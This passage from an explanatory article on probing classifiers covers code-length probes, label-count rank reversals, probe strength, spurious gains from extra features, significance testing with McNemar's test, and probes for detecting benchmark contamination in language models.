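2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with all the labels sent so far until none remain.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, … and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, the total is

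L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

In an example with 800 labels in four classes, the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. The first block takes 200 bits to encode. With encoder A, the later blocks take 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 520 bits. With encoder B, they take 1.6, 1.2 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 720 bits. The last probes are equally good, but encoder B's probe needed more labels to reach that level.

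Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two large hidden layers. Each cell shows the result for the real tags first, then the result for the random tags.

| ELMo features | Accuracy | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to encode. Code length also separates trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech experiment, probe accuracy was 97.8% on a trained first layer and 95.7% on a random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

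They also tried a code that includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and its results agreed closely with those of the first code. Training with this code also removed unneeded units from the probe. When the probe read the first layer's representations, its two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units with real tags, and 272 and 260 with random tags. Learning the real tags therefore took a smaller probe as well as fewer labels.

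### Rankings that reverse with more labels

Code length still depends on the number of labels sent. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, recommend plotting a probe's loss against the number of labels. Accuracy comparisons usually use one point on this curve, and code length is the area beneath it. If two encoders' curves cross, either measure can rank the encoders differently at different label counts.

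Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of certain bits in a 100-bit input are 1. Encoder A outputs the label but flips it at random 10% of the time. Encoder B outputs the 100 raw bits. A probe on A can be 90% accurate from the start and never improves. A probe on B is near chance until it has about 100 suitable examples, and it can then solve for the relevant bits exactly and reach 100%.

Whitney and colleagues also found real crossings when they compared three representations of the handwritten digits in MNIST by probe loss, where lower is better.

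| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on MNIST | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

The autoencoder ranks first with 60 labels and last with 31,936. The right-hand column shows one of the measures they propose, the number of labels needed to reach a set quality. With too few labels, the experimenter can only report that the target has not been reached. The experimenter also has to choose the target, and a different target can change the ranking too.

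The same thing happens with large image encoders. These ImageNet scores come from Dubois and colleagues:

| Encoder | All labels | 1% of labels | Three per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 85.0 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| MSN, ViT-L | 79.9 | 74.9 | 69.8 |

CLIP leads by 5 points with all the labels but trails by 7 points with three labels per class. In the federated study, refitting two heads on 200 images also hid most of the difference between their encoders. A probe comparison should therefore use about as many labels as the intended application will have, or report scores across the full range of label counts.

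### Weak probes or strong ones?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes with little room to memorise, so that a high score says something about the features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the most accurate probe available. Its argument starts from a probe's cross-entropy on new data, L_q. This average penalty equals the uncertainty that remains about the label once the features are known, plus an extra cost for wrong probabilities. The extra cost can't be negative, so

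I(h(x); y) ≥ H(y) − L_q

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the features. Every probe gives a lower limit on the information in the features, and the probe with the smallest penalty gives the highest limit. A deliberately weak probe can only make the estimate worse.

The paper also objects to selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words and tags, so probes that are bad at memorising get higher selectivity scores, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language. Instead of using random labels, the paper compares the features with a version of them that has lost some information. For BERT, this version was one vector for each word, the same in every sentence.

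In theory, BERT's features contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fixed word vectors do, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. Yet the probe did worse with BERT's features in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, it had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left with BERT's features and 0.23 with the fixed vectors. Each estimate came from the best of 50 neural networks, so when labels are limited, even a strong probe can recover much less information than the features contain.

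Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, took the features of networks that predict molecular properties and subtracted everything a linear model could predict from each molecule's chemical composition. A flexible probe made of many decision trees could still recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier calls these scores misleading and recommends linear probes.

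The tree probe's result is misleading only as a measure of what is linearly readable. Removing the linear traces of composition leaves the nonlinear ones, which the trees found. Testing whether the features still revealed the composition required this stronger probe, because a linear one would have wrongly suggested that they did not.

A strong probe tests whether information is present in a representation, for example after someone has tried to remove it, while a weak probe tests whether a given simple readout can use that information. Ranking encoders requires a weak probe, because no encoder's output can contain more information than the raw pixels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and probe complexity as two goals to trade off, so no single probe has to be chosen in advance.

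The choice of probe may matter less for rankings than for claims about what a network encodes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, notes that a few studies got higher scores from complex probes but similar relative trends. When Spiridonov and colleagues switched from a linear decoder to their widest one, the sign of the difference between trained and random layers stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases.

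### A better score without new information

Adding features to a probe can improve its score even when they carry no new information, though some studies treat any improvement as evidence that they do. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show this in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. They studied probes that use an image classifier's confidence and its internal routing signals, such as which sub-networks process an image, to predict whether its answer is correct.

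A toy example is enough to make their first argument. Let an output O be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model be correct with probability σ(O²), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 73% when O is −1 or 1 and 50% when O is 0. A logistic probe on O computes σ(aO + b). The model is correct equally often at −1 and 1, so the best slope a is zero, and the probe predicts 65% for every value of O. Its average penalty is 0.645 nats (the unit of natural logarithms).

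Adding a feature R = O² lets the probe predict σ(R), which is exactly right, and the penalty falls to 0.619. R contains no new information, because it can be computed from O. It helps only because a logistic probe given O alone cannot represent a function of O². The gain would remain with more data, or if the first probe's input were padded with zeros to give both probes the same number of weights.

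They then tested how often false gains occur with real features. They kept the outputs and routing signals of six trained vision transformers but drew new "correct" and "incorrect" labels using only a function of the model's confidence, so routing could add nothing. A probe with one hidden layer still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe never did.

The toy example can't explain these gains, because a logistic probe on confidence alone could already fit the new labels. The gains came from the rule for ending training, which kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, even though the comparison scored the probes' probabilities. Accuracy doesn't depend on how confident a prediction is, so the rule often kept a confidence-only probe from too early in training, on average from pass 18 instead of pass 56. That probe was poorly fitted, which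 made the probe with extra features look better.

Choosing the version from the same training runs by its probability score cut the false gains from 50 in 120 tests to none. In another implementation, replacing the routing with pure noise produced 80 false gains in 120 tests, and choosing by probability score again removed them all. But the corrected comparison also missed a weak signal of about 0.005 nats that Liang and colleagues had planted, detecting it in none of 20 trials in either of two settings. A test that compared the real routing signals with plausible reshuffled ones detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

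### Is the gap larger than chance?

A probe and a head may also differ simply because of the images in the test set. If a classifier's accuracy is p on n test images, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

An accuracy of 75% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.43 points. For two such classifiers tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.61 points, so a probe that beats the head by 0.8 points is only 1.3 standard errors ahead.

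A probe and a head normally share a test set, which allows a better comparison. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. If the head alone is right on b images and the probe alone is right on c, then

z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the probe again leads by 0.8 percentage points on 10,000 images, then c − b = 80.

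| Only the head is right (b) | Only the probe is right (c) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 240 | 4.0 |
| 1,460 | 1,540 | 1.5 |

The same lead in accuracy is convincing when the two sets of predictions rarely differ and inconclusive when they differ often. Researchers need the individual predictions to run this test, but many papers publish only the two accuracies.

McNemar's test treats both classifiers as fixed, so it leaves out the random variation from fitting the probe. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer scored 0.17 points higher than its second with one random seed and 0.10 points lower with another. On their 56,684 test words, the standard error of each accuracy is only about 0.07 points. Measuring the variation from fitting requires refitting the probe with several seeds and, ideally, several samples of training labels.

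### Looking for leaked test questions

All of these problems arise when researchers use a probe to find out whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. They record the model's activations on the suspect questions and on reference questions that it can't have seen, then train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. If training made the suspect questions familiar to the model, the probe might detect that, but it can also separate the sets by any difference in topic, style or date.

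Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports that an earlier detector of this kind had an AUC of 69.8 (chance is 50) when the two sets came from different periods. On deliberately contaminated models, with both sets drawn from the same dataset, its AUCs were only 54.0 and 51.9.

Braun's protocol extends the idea of control tasks. One control uses random labels, and another trains the strongest possible classifier on surface features of the text alone. The probe reads the activations before the answer appears, since otherwise it might only detect that some questions are easy for the model. The protocol then measures how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the pattern found in a matched placebo comparison. It tests significance by shuffling the labels many times and refitting the probe each time. In simulations without contamination, this test gave false alarms 2% of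 the time, compared with up to 9% for resampling questions while keeping the probe fixed.

On real models, the placebo correction itself added error. When Braun re-estimated it with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the results from shuffled labels. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, or 2.43 standard deviations from zero in a normal approximation. If the correction adds an independent error 1.35 times as large as the shuffled-label spread, the total spread grows by a factor of √(1 + 1.35²), or 1.68, and the result is only 1.45 standard deviations from zero. Braun's own recalculation gave a p-value of 0.0745. None of the models showed contamination, including those Braun knew to be contaminated.
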